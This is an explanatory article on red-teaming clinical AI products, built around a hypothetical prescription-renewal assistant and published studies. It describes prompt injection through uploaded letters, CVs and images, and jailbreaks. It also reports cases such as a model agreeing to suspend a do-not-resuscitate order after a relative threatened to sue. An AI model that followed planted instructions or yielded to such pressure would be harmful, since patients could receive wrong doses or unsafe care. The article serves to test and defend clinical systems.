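# Independent adversarial testing of clinical AI systems, and how it compares with developers' internal red-teaming

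## What can go wrong when someone tries to mislead a clinical AI system?

A clinical AI system is a deployed product that uses artificial intelligence in the care of patients. It includes the AI model, the developer's instructions to the model, the tools and data sources the model can use, the fixed checks around it and the people who review its output. Most of the newer products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. This makes them flexible, but it also lets people mislead them with ordinary words. Developers look for such failures before release, and outsiders sometimes do so afterwards.

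### What the tools do

For years hospitals used AI mostly to predict. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive tools in their electronic health records, for example to estimate which inpatients might develop sepsis, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026). The study's main finding is that tools that write text have become more common than predictive ones.

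The clinical AI tools that patients use are mostly chatbots. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*. Other chatbots are built into a hospital's patient portal. Ask Emmie, from the health-records company Epic, answers questions using the patient's own chart. It grew out of an assistant that helps patients book appointments and deal with bills, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*.

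Clinicians are more likely to use an ambient scribe, which records the consultation with consent and drafts a note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic, defines it in roughly these terms. Epic's scribe also recommends orders. In TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, described turning it from a passive scribe into an "active assistant".

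A third use is evidence search, in which the system answers a clinician's question by finding and condensing research, drug labels or treatment guidance. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a product that searches thousands of medical sources and can now also read an authorised patient's Epic record, so searching the literature and reading the chart are no longer clearly separate uses.

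Some clinical AI systems are agents, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines as software that interacts with its environment and takes self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. Epic's chief medical officer told TechTarget that one of the company's tools reads chest X-ray reports and, when a report mentions an unexpected finding that needs follow-up, adds the finding to the patient's record and schedules the appointment (*Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*). In October 2026 Epic enabled its agents to fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

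### A prescription-renewal assistant

An invented product will make the failures easier to follow. A woman who takes a daily blood-pressure tablet is about to run out, and she opens a chat on her phone to renew the prescription. Five parts handle her request:

- a chat model, which asks her questions and answers hers;
- a system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions that the model receives before her first message, with the questions to ask and the limits to keep to;
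- a summary note of the conversation, which the model writes for a physician;
- a rule-based drug list, ordinary software outside the model that compares the drug's name with the names the service may renew, and blocks everything else whatever the model has written;
- escalation to a human, which the model triggers when the patient reports a worrying symptom or wants something the service does not offer.

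In a routine case, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and the physician reads the note later that day. In an escalated case, the physician reads the note before deciding. The assistant is a simplified example, not any company's product, though Utah has had a real renewal service.

The drug list is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on how the model interprets the conversation. The model decides when to escalate, and the physician relies on a note the model wrote unless she opens the full transcript. Misleading the model can therefore weaken both human safeguards too.

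### Why a model confuses instructions with data

To answer the woman, the assistant combines the system prompt, her messages and the contents of anything she has uploaded, in that order, into one long text. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats. Developers label the parts of the text and train models to give the system prompt priority. But the labels are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that nothing in the system enforces.

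NIST compares prompt injection to an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. NIST considers the two similar because data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the surname to the database in a slot whose contents it never executes, but a language model has no such slot. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real authority whom someone with less authority can talk into using that authority. He thinks developers can make the confusion rarer and limit the damage, but may never eliminate it.

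Both accounts give the same cause, the missing boundary between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models by planting instructions in text they were only supposed to process. The best model treated the planted instruction as data 73.2% of the time and the worst 13.3%, and larger models did no better than small ones. Those models are now old, but Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) provide newer evidence in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, which studies a milder confusion that involves no attacker. They gave 20 models a passage to edit, with an offhand remark from the user on the line below. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited passage, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Adding a blank line between the passage and the remark did not help, but putting markers around the passage lowered the rate in 19 of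 the 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, where it fell from 32.0% to 11.7%. When the researchers also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers, the rate fell to zero in all three frontier models.

So explicit boundaries can work very well when everyone cooperates. But the remarks in that benchmark contained no requests to the model. An attacker would make a request and can keep rewording it until the boundary fails.

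### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that a model treats as instructions instead of data. It is direct if the user types it. For example, a patient might send the renewal assistant a line that looks like one of the developer's settings, and the assistant might then answer in rhyme for the rest of the conversation. The rhyming is harmless, but the assistant has followed her line as if it were part of the system prompt, and a different line might have made it skip its question about side effects.

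In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the system reads, such as a document, image, record or web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV so that a recruiter's AI approves the application, while the recruiter sees an ordinary CV. In medicine, the instructions could arrive in an outside document or a clinical note from another hospital, according to Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. They also cite an experiment in which instructions inside images made models worse at detecting malignant lesions, so a filter that examines only typed text would miss some of these attacks. Attackers can also use plug-ins and other outside components, according to *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*.

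A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should refuse. For example, a hospital chatbot that declines to write insults might write a rude limerick about the user's cat if the user presents the request as fiction.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, and sources separate them differently. NIST groups jailbreaks with direct prompt injection, as attacks by the system's own user, while Goh and colleagues call jailbreaking "related but distinct". The distinction is useful for a clinical product. A jailbreak usually produces output that looks wrong, such as advice on misusing a drug, and software can scan for that. An injection may produce a normal-looking sentence, such as "Patient takes 40 mg daily", that is false but contains nothing for a safeguard to refuse.

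### Who causes the failure

The person most obviously likely to mislead a clinical AI system is a patient who wants a drug that the service should not give him. He can type anything into his own chat and try again as often as the service allows. He may not need a prompt injection or a jailbreak. He can lie about his last blood test, as people lie to doctors, and the model will properly treat the lie as data. A test that tries only technical tricks will miss this kind of deception.

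An attacker can also mislead the system without ever logging in, by planting text in a page or file that it will later read. The victim is then the user, who may be a clinician with far more access to records than any patient has.

The third person means no harm. She is worried, so she pastes in the medication list from an old discharge letter and types underneath that she thinks she used to take more. If the model adds her remark to the list, a doubtful memory becomes an entry. Panthi and colleagues found similar errors in ordinary editing. When a user mentioned having barely slept, one model added a sleepless night to the technical question it was revising. Such errors were more common when the remark suited the pasted material, such as a code comment below a piece of code. The three frontier models incorporated between 56% and 65% of these remarks, compared with 19% to 32% of casual ones.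 A comment about a dose below a list of doses seems to suit the material in the same way. However, the experiment did not involve a medical product, so its percentages cannot be applied to one.

### From a bad output to a harmed patient

Suppose the woman takes 10 mg of her tablet, but the model has arrived at 40 mg for one of these reasons. The consequences depend on where that number is used.

If the model only tells a patient, wrongly, that her dose is 40 mg, the failure is unsafe text. It harms her if she believes it and acts on it, though the label on her old packet might well stop her.

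If the number goes into the summary note, it corrupts the record. A figure that was open to doubt in the chat stays there and looks like a clinical finding. The next physician may rely on it, and the next AI system may too, since products such as the one OpenAI describes summarise medication changes from the chart. An instruction planted in one hospital's note could reach another hospital's software the same way.

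If the assistant sends a 40 mg prescription to the pharmacy, it has taken an unsafe action without anyone else having to be misled first. The drug list doesn't block the prescription because the drug is permitted and the list contains only names, not doses. It would have blocked an opioid regardless of what was said in the conversation. When the physician compares the note with the prescription later that day, they agree because the same model wrote both.

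Designers can add safeguards against this. Goh and colleagues describe a discharge assistant that drafts medication changes but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the list. That helps to the extent that the clinician checks the draft against something other than the assistant's own account. David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, and cites a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing material from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under that rule, a renewal assistant could read an uploaded letter from an unknown sender but could not send a prescription based on it.

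### Red-teaming, and who does it

NIST defines red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including behaviour that nobody foresaw. It differs from measuring how a product performs in normal use. When OpenAI asked physicians to rate ChatGPT's work with connected health records, they judged 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings. The tasks included pre-visit reviews and handoff summaries, and the company's announcement describes no attempt to mislead the system. A system could score this high and still have any of the failures described above.

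Internal testing is done by the developer's own staff. Commissioned testing is done by outsiders whom the developer selects, pays or admits on its own terms. Independent testing is done by outsiders who choose the scope and may publish without the developer's consent. A security firm under contract to the developer is therefore doing commissioned work, however aggressive its methods, unless the contract lets the firm choose the scope and decide whether to publish.

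## What do a developer's own tests check, and what do they leave out?

The developer of the renewal assistant can start testing it long before a patient uses it. The developer's tests range from automatic checks on single components to monitoring real conversations.

### Unit tests

A unit test automatically checks that one component gives the expected output for a fixed input. One unit test for the assistant checks that the drug list blocks an opioid when given its name. The list treats the same name the same way every time, so a single pass is enough to show that it blocks that name. The developer can test every drug the pharmacy stocks in seconds.

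The assistant could pass all of these tests and still send the woman's 40 mg prescription, because nobody designed the list to check doses. A unit test compares a component with its specification, so it can't reveal what the specification omits.

Unit tests work less well on the model itself. The developer can check that the model escalates when a patient types "chest pain", but the model may react differently to "my chest feels tight", and sometimes to the same words on a second run. Developers can test many variants of each input to look for such differences. *Challenges in Evaluating and Monitoring Medical AI* (Talby, 2025) describes LangTest, an open-source library that generates thousands of altered versions of a starting set of questions, in more than 50 categories. Superficial changes can greatly affect performance. Talby's slides quote a finding that models' performance dropped by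 30 to 50% when the correct answer to a question was an "NA" option.

### Synthetic cases

A synthetic case is an invented patient or conversation that testers use in place of real records. In one case, a 58-year-old might ask the assistant for her usual tablet and mention, three messages in, that she gets dizzy when she stands up. The assistant should escalate. The developer then varies the case by changing the patient's age, misspelling the drug or having the patient give two different doses. If the assistant escalates every version that includes the dizziness, it can probably recognise that complaint when a patient volunteers it. The developer learns little about how the assistant would handle a patient who is just as dizzy but doesn't say so because she wants the tablets.

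The developer also needs cases in which the assistant should not escalate, because a system that sends everyone to a physician never misses an emergency. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a vendor's benchmark of 20 models on 900 cases, penalises both missed and needless escalations. According to Cortico, GPT-5.2 missed only 2% of serious cases but escalated 40% of benign ones. The six highest-scoring models missed a similar share of serious cases and escalated 27% to 29% of benign ones. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored worse than a rule of escalating every patient.

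Models can write the test cases themselves. Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, tested MediPhi, a family of small medical models from their employer, Microsoft. They gave GPT-4o five safety policies, such as not giving dangerous medical advice, and had it write 100 patient questions for each. A second model, o3-mini, rated the questions for quality, and 466 of the 500 were kept. People then reviewed those. This method is quick and cheap, but it produces single questions, and the dizzy patient's problem emerges only during a conversation.

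OpenAI relied more on physicians for HealthBench, a public benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. It worked with 262 physicians, and the conversations came from synthetic generation and human adversarial testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder successor for clinical work. About a third of its examples come from physicians who deliberately looked for weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

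Clinicians can also test a system by playing patients. Hippocratic AI, whose agents call patients, says in its *Polaris 3.0* announcement that it hired 6,234 US-licensed clinicians who made over 307,038 test calls, or about 49 each. Because the company chose and paid them, their work is closer to commissioned testing than to internal testing. A call tests the whole product over many turns, which a list of questions can't do. But the number of calls only measures effort. To judge safety, a reader would also need to know how many calls went wrong and whether any callers tried to mislead the agent.

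### Scripted attacks

A scripted red-team suite is a fixed list of hostile inputs. Software runs each one and scores the response against the expected behaviour. In one entry for the assistant, a patient falsely claims a doctor's authority to get a drug the service doesn't offer, and the assistant is expected to refuse. A pass shows that the assistant resisted that input on that run.

How far a developer can generalise from its test results depends on which prompts it used. Corbeil and colleagues tested the MediPhi models on two public collections of jailbreaks. On JailbreakBench, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate. On WildJailbreak, most of the models complied with about half of the requests and refused only about a fifth outright. If the researchers had used only JailbreakBench, the models would have appeared safer.

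Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, built a much broader suite at John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical language models. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios in nine categories, including clinical accuracy, privacy and bias, and the researchers drew 690 at random. A scenario could include changes to its wording or to the patient's demographic details, missing context or a contradiction. Eleven models answered all 690, and each answer received a score between 0 and 1. Six of the models illustrate the results:

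| Model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has the third-highest mean of the 11 models, yet it failed at least one scenario completely. Scoring zero instead of a perfect score on one of 690 scenarios lowers the mean by only 0.0014, so it hardly affects the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much older and weaker model, but its worst answer scored as high as GPT-5's. Feier and colleagues conclude that developers should report the minimum and the spread as well as the mean. That seems right, although a minimum is a single answer and might not recur on a second run. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports a similar gap on HealthBench, where worst-case performance was a third lower than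 typical performance and models remained unreliable in emergencies.

All nine researchers behind the John Snow Labs suite work for the company, so it matters whether the company also made any of the models tested. The paper identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the makers of their models, but neither the paper nor the workshop slides by Feier and colleagues name the maker of X-BAI, CALM v2 or CALM v3. X-BAI came first, and readers can't tell from either source whether it is the company's own product.

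### What 300 passes are worth

Even if the assistant passes all 300 attacks in its suite, its true failure rate could be above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.5%, this chance is 22%, so luck could easily explain the clean result. For a rate of 1%, it is 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance is exactly 5%, which here is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

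So the developer can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. That could still mean nearly 100 failures in 10,000 conversations of the same kind. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the assistant would have to pass about 3,000 cases without a failure.

Even this claim holds only if the 300 attacks are a random sample of the attacks the developer wants to cover. In practice somebody wrote them, perhaps by rewording a few ideas. If the suite consists of ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and the assistant resists either all the wordings of an idea or none, the developer has only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26%. No bound from the suite applies to attacks left out of it, or to an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

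### Scoring by another model

John Snow Labs collected 7,590 answers from the 11 models, too many for a few clinicians to read at every release. Developers therefore use another language model as a judge and give it each answer with a list of criteria. A judge for the renewal assistant might check each transcript for a question about side effects. If the judge finds one, the assistant passes, even if the patient reported a bad reaction and the assistant renewed the drug anyway.

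HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports agreement of 55% to 75% for both comparisons, so a judge can match a physician by this standard and still grade many answers incorrectly.

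The John Snow Labs suite used GPT-5 as the judge, although GPT-5 was also one of the models being tested and came second. People reviewed 760 of the answers, about 10%, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections were on topics such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 had scored answers too highly when they sounded sympathetic but left out a safety step. The other 6,830 scores depend on GPT-5 alone. Corbeil and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the patient questions and to grade the answers, so anything it tends to overlook could be missing from both the questions and the grading.

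Kocaman, who also worked on the John Snow Labs suite, has warned elsewhere that models used as judges distort results by favouring their own output. The problem may be broader than favouritism. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMed-R1*, used three judges to compare 12 models, including SafeMed-R1, a medical model from their own Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. GPT-5-mini ranked tenth for safety with GPT-4o as judge but tied for first with a large Qwen3 model as judge, so GPT-4o ranked a model from its own company lower than Qwen3 did. Ding and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores, which makes the result less dependent on any one judge but does not remove the errors they share.

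A lenient judge also raises the upper bound on the failure rate when it records no failures in the 300 attacks. If it recognises only half of the real failures, the bound is about 2% instead of 1%.

### Agreement with clinicians

Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision. Suppose a physician reviews 200 renewal requests without seeing the assistant's decisions and agrees with it on 192. Concordance is then 96%, which means the assistant usually decides ordinary requests as she would. Someone still has to read the eight disagreements individually, because all of them could be trivial or one could involve a patient with failing kidneys. The figure also means little if she worked from the assistant's own summary.

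Comparing only final diagnoses can also miss poor reasoning. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models the details of 29 published cases bit by bit, as they might emerge in a clinic. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but all of them failed more than 80% of the time to list appropriate possible diagnoses along the way, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*.

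Clinicians also grade inconsistently. In HealthBench, physicians who graded the same answer on the same criterion disagreed 22.5% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could therefore get somewhat more consistent grades by writing fuller cases, but the improvement would be limited because these flaws explain only about 3% of the variation.

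Ding and colleagues wrote 30 cases that each contained at least one medication hazard, such as a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Three experts rated answers from SafeMed-R1 and from five junior doctors without knowing which was which. The model did about as well as the doctors on correctness and better on medication safety. This is a harder test than a sample of routine renewals, but it is small. By the calculation above, a system that handled all 30 cases perfectly could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%.

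OpenAI's pre-launch test of ChatGPT for Clinicians was far larger. The Decoder reports that physicians tried 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation contributed one response, about 28 did not get that rating. Like the company's test with connected health records, this one measured performance in normal use.

### Live monitoring

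After release, the developer could monitor the assistant with software that compares each prescription with the last dose the pharmacy dispensed and alerts the physician to any change. This would catch the 40 mg error whether it came from an attack, a patient's bad memory or the model itself, so the developer wouldn't have to foresee the cause. It would not catch a patient who lied about her blood test and got the usual dose. If the alert goes out after the prescription does, the patient may already have the tablets.

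OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automatic monitors that flag possible factual errors in answers to health questions. The share of responses with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months. The announcement does not give the starting or final rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Across a billion responses, even 0.29% would be 2.9 million responses with a flagged error. The monitors also count only the errors they detect, and a check on general medical facts could easily miss a dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

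### What insiders do well

A developer's staff can see the system prompt, the logs and the output of every component. If a note gives the wrong dose, they can trace the error to the chat, an uploaded letter or the model's summary, then fix the problem and retest the same day.

Developers can also repeat the whole suite whenever anything changes. If the model's supplier updates it overnight, they can run the 300 attacks early the next morning, and a case that passed the day before but now fails suggests that the update caused the failure. An outside team that tests the product once a year can't check each update this way.

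Developers can also fix problems early by training the model on its failures. Ding and colleagues wrote about 10,000 hostile medical queries, including requests for unauthorised prescriptions, and used them in the last stage of training SafeMed-R1. On a separate benchmark where 1 is the safest score and 5 the most harmful, the model averaged 1.10, compared with 1.33 for the model it was built on. Most of that improvement came from earlier training on clinical, safety and ethics material, which lowered the score to 1.18. The stage with the hostile queries lowered it by another 0.08.

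### Where the blind spots are

The people who design a product's defences usually also write its tests. If it never occurs to them that a letter from another clinic could contain instructions to the model, they will neither defend against it nor test for it, and the product may still pass every test. Adding clinicians helps with some of this. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 46 people, 18 with a clinical background, looked for harmful answers to realistic clinical questions. It argues that clinicians can spot failures that developers without medical training may not recognise. But the organisers asked participants to act in good faith, as a clinician using the tool would, so they were not looking for ways to deceive the models.

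A fixed list also becomes less informative as the developer uses it. Each time an attack succeeds, the developer repairs the product until that attack fails, and eventually the product passes the whole list. By then the score mostly shows that the repairs worked. Public lists can also suffer from what Kocaman calls data contamination, where the test questions were in the model's training data.

Tests of separate parts can miss failures that arise when the parts work together. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself, nearly 11 points lower than inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product around the model helped there, but it could as easily do harm, for instance by giving the model a document with planted instructions and a tool that sends prescriptions. Feier and colleagues acknowledge that their single prompts and responses don't fully reflect clinical workflows. Even if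 the renewal assistant's drug list passed its unit tests and its model passed the scripted attacks, the product could still send out 40 mg because nobody had tested what happens when an old letter contradicts the patient.

Finally, a developer has a financial interest in doing well on its own tests. John Snow Labs' product page *Medical LLM* reports a test of 1,000 red-teaming questions. The company's own model passed 95%, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the page calls it the most robust model in the evaluation. Its lead of ten questions over Claude Opus 5 is about what chance would produce. The page also lists the model as best on 12 of 13 tasks in another benchmark, but a few lines later gives the number as 9.

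Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as Microsoft's researchers did with WildJailbreak. But their case study's stated goal was to show that MediPhi had largely kept the safety of the model it came from. On a benchmark of unethical requests from doctors, again scored from 1 to 5, the original model averaged 1.46 and MediPhi's best clinical version averaged 1.99. Corbeil and colleagues called this a minimal change in behaviour, because a response that carries warnings and breaks no policy can still score a 2. They may be right, but a tester with no stake in MediPhi might have started by reporting that its best clinical model was also its least safe on this benchmark.

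## How does an independent adversarial evaluation differ from internal red-teaming?

If an outside tester reran the developer's 300 scripted attacks, the renewal assistant would probably pass them all again. In a good independent evaluation, testers look for failures that aren't on the list by using adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the system has just done, and the developer can't steer the search or withhold the results. The developer's own staff can also run adaptive attacks, but their work remains under the developer's control.

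### How the testers work

The testers start by defining the harm. For the renewal assistant, the harm could be a prescription that reaches the pharmacy at a dose the patient doesn't take. Any route to that outcome counts, whether it involves a lie, a planted instruction or an honest slip. A scripted test suite starts from inputs instead, so it can miss any route its writers didn't think of.

The definition of harm has to fit the setting. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, defined harms to safety, privacy, accuracy and fairness before their testing event. For example, they counted identifying details as a privacy failure in a message to an outsider, but not in a summary for use inside a health system.

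Next, the testers decide whom to imitate and what that person can do. A patient who wants a drug he shouldn't have can use only the chat, but he can come back every evening. Someone who plants instructions in a letter may never see how the assistant responded. *The PIEE Cycle*, a framework for red-teaming AI in clinical decision-making, describes a user who claims to be a senior surgeon and wants to operate although the patient's diabetes is poorly controlled. A real surgeon who did this would be mistaken, not malicious, and his rank would put pressure on the model. A scripted test suite can include inputs from all these people, but a hospital can't tell from the overall pass rate which of them the product can withstand.

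Before attacking, the testers map the system by listing everything the model reads and everything its output can change. A map of the renewal assistant would show that the drug list checks names but not doses, and that the physician compares the prescription with a note written by the same model. A test suite that scores only the model's replies would miss both weaknesses. The developer's staff can draw the map from their own documents, while outsiders with limited access may have to infer it from the product's behaviour.

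Suppose a tester playing a patient asks for a higher dose, and the assistant refuses because his blood pressure readings are normal. A scripted test suite would record a pass. But the tester has learned that the decision depends on readings he supplies himself, so he can use his next conversation to find out whether the assistant ever verifies them.

Some failures appear only after several turns, so a test suite that scores only the first reply misses them. In one conversation from Chang and colleagues' event, GPT-3.5 played an oncologist while a relative demanded the reversal of a patient's do-not-resuscitate order. The model first offered to review the records and discuss the decision. When the relative threatened to sue, it wrote that it would suspend the order for the night.

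When something goes wrong in the chat, the testers trace it through the rest of the system. They check whether a false dose reaches the summary note, whether the physician would notice it there and whether the prescription goes out. An alarming reply may get no further than the drug list, while an unremarkable sentence about 40 mg may reach the pharmacy. A test suite that checks only the replies would probably mistake the alarming one for the more serious failure.

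The testers also try to reproduce each failure in fresh conversations. If it recurs in 40 of 50, most users who took the same steps would encounter it, while a failure that occurs once may have been chance. A scripted suite is very good at repeating tests, but it always uses the same inputs. After the developer repairs a failure, the testers look for other ways to produce the same harm, because the repair may have blocked only the wording they reported.

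Finally, clinicians judge the results. Chang and colleagues found that bad answers tended to be subtle and slow to verify. Some cited real articles, with the right authors, journal and year, but the articles didn't support the medical claim. Software that checked only whether the references existed would have accepted them.

### What 80 testers found in ChatGPT

Chang and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, with at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. They wrote prompts for tasks a doctor might give a chatbot, such as summarising a note, drafting a message to a patient or planning treatment. They could use invented patient notes or make up their own cases. The organisers told them to avoid hostile commands that nobody would type in real care, so the event tested awkward and leading requests but did little to test prompt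 injection.

The organisers ran the 376 prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access in late 2023, and on GPT-4o in September 2024. Two medical students graded each response, and a third settled any disagreement. They judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors, a third showed bias and nearly a quarter could have harmed a patient.

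These models are now obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest. Even in 2023, the rates didn't measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to expose its weaknesses. The 20.1% therefore isn't comparable with the safety ratings of around 99% that OpenAI reports from physicians' normal use.

GPT-3.5 answered 279 of the prompts appropriately, but 81 of those got an inappropriate answer from at least one of the newer models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be chance. Still, a developer who upgrades the model can't assume the new one will pass every case the old one passed.

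The models also failed on indirect requests. They answered that it was not acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but when participants asked for a letter that contained a diagnosis and would be left in a company lobby, the models wrote it without a warning. A test suite that only checked whether the models could state the privacy rule would have missed this failure.

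The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* found red-teaming in seven of the studies it covered, including Chang and colleagues', and describes it as particularly valuable for finding new kinds of failure that other methods might miss. Chang and colleagues' event supports this view for single models answering questions. It can't show how a whole product would have used the answers, because the chatbots weren't connected to a patient's record or a pharmacy.

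### An automated attacker against 15 models

Eighty people can't gather every time a supplier updates a model. Pan, Jian and colleagues automated the search and applied it to 15 models in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, published in *Nature Health* in July 2026. Its main figures match those in their 2025 preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks*, which is longer and describes the method in full.

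The best-known result comes from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers added a sixteenth model for this test. The models' median score on the ordinary questions was 86%. For each model, the researchers then took 100 questions it had answered correctly and gave them to an attacking agent built on OpenAI's o3. The agent could alter a question in six ways, separately or in combination. If the model still answered correctly, the agent reviewed the earlier attempts and applied a different alteration or combination to the original question. It stopped when the model answered incorrectly or after five rounds.

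The median model failed on 94 of its 100 questions. The most resistant, o4-mini, failed on 69, and three models failed on all 100. Failing any round counted as failing the question, so these figures are higher than the error rate on any single altered question. The overall rates were repeatable. In three runs of the whole attack, o3 failed on an average of 77.3% of questions, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

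Pan and colleagues call each of these failures a jailbreak, but a wrong exam answer doesn't mean that an attack got past a safeguard. They also told the models throughout the attacks that more than one option could be correct, although the original exam allows only one. That change alone had lowered three models' scores by more than 35%, so it may explain some of their later failures.

Whether the result matters for patients depends on how realistic the alterations are. Pan and colleagues rated this themselves:

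| Alteration | What changes in the question | Researchers' own realism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right answer | Low |
| Question inversion | The model must pick what is not the best answer | Low |
| Choice expansion | Four or five options become eight or nine | Low |
| Narrative distraction | The case gains irrelevant details | Medium |
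| Cognitive bait | Added sentences favour a wrong answer | High |
| Physiological impossibility | One number becomes impossible | High |

Question inversion was the most effective technique, with an average failure rate of 60%, but it is among the least realistic. A model had to select every option that was not the best treatment or diagnosis, and it got no credit for a partial list. Doctors rarely need such a list. Pan and colleagues argue that a model that fails this test is matching surface patterns instead of understanding the medicine. They may be right about how models reason, but that is little help in estimating how often a patient would get bad advice.

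The impossible numbers are much closer to clinical work. In one published example, a result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, rises from 4.2 to 420. People do make such typing errors, and a renewal assistant ought to flag a 100 mg dose for a patient who has always taken 10 mg. The models in the exam had an extra option stating that the text contained impossible information, a hint that a real chart doesn't give.

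The cognitive bait seems less realistic than its rating suggests. Although a senior colleague's mistaken opinion can mislead people, the agent inserted the wrong exam option into stock sentences, and one published example describes a recent patient whose "diagnosis" is a biochemical mechanism. Two physicians checked samples of several kinds of alteration to see whether the questions were still valid, but not whether such questions would occur in a clinic.

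A second experiment by Pan and colleagues gives better evidence about realistic pressure. They altered 192 HealthBench conversations and tested the six models that had scored best on the originals. They used only the three alterations with medium or high ratings and allowed one attempt per case. The models failed in 76% of cases on average. A failure meant that the alteration led the model to miss one physician-written criterion it had previously met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. Unrealistic exam tricks therefore can't explain the whole problem, though missing some criteria would matter much less than missing an emergency.

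The study's other main figures depend less on adaptive attacks. The models leaked private information in 86% of 81 scenarios, but in response to plain requests, so a fixed list of those scenarios would have found the same leaks. In the bias test, a single sentence of pressure, such as an authority's opinion, changed 81% of recommendations. Changes to the patient's identity, language and emotional tone each altered about 24%.

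The researchers report a 74% rate for factual errors. They used 131 unmodified prompts from Chang and colleagues' public dataset, selected because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already failed on every one. The figure therefore describes performance on known hard cases. Their use of the dataset also shows a benefit of publishing an outside test, since other researchers can reuse the failures it found.

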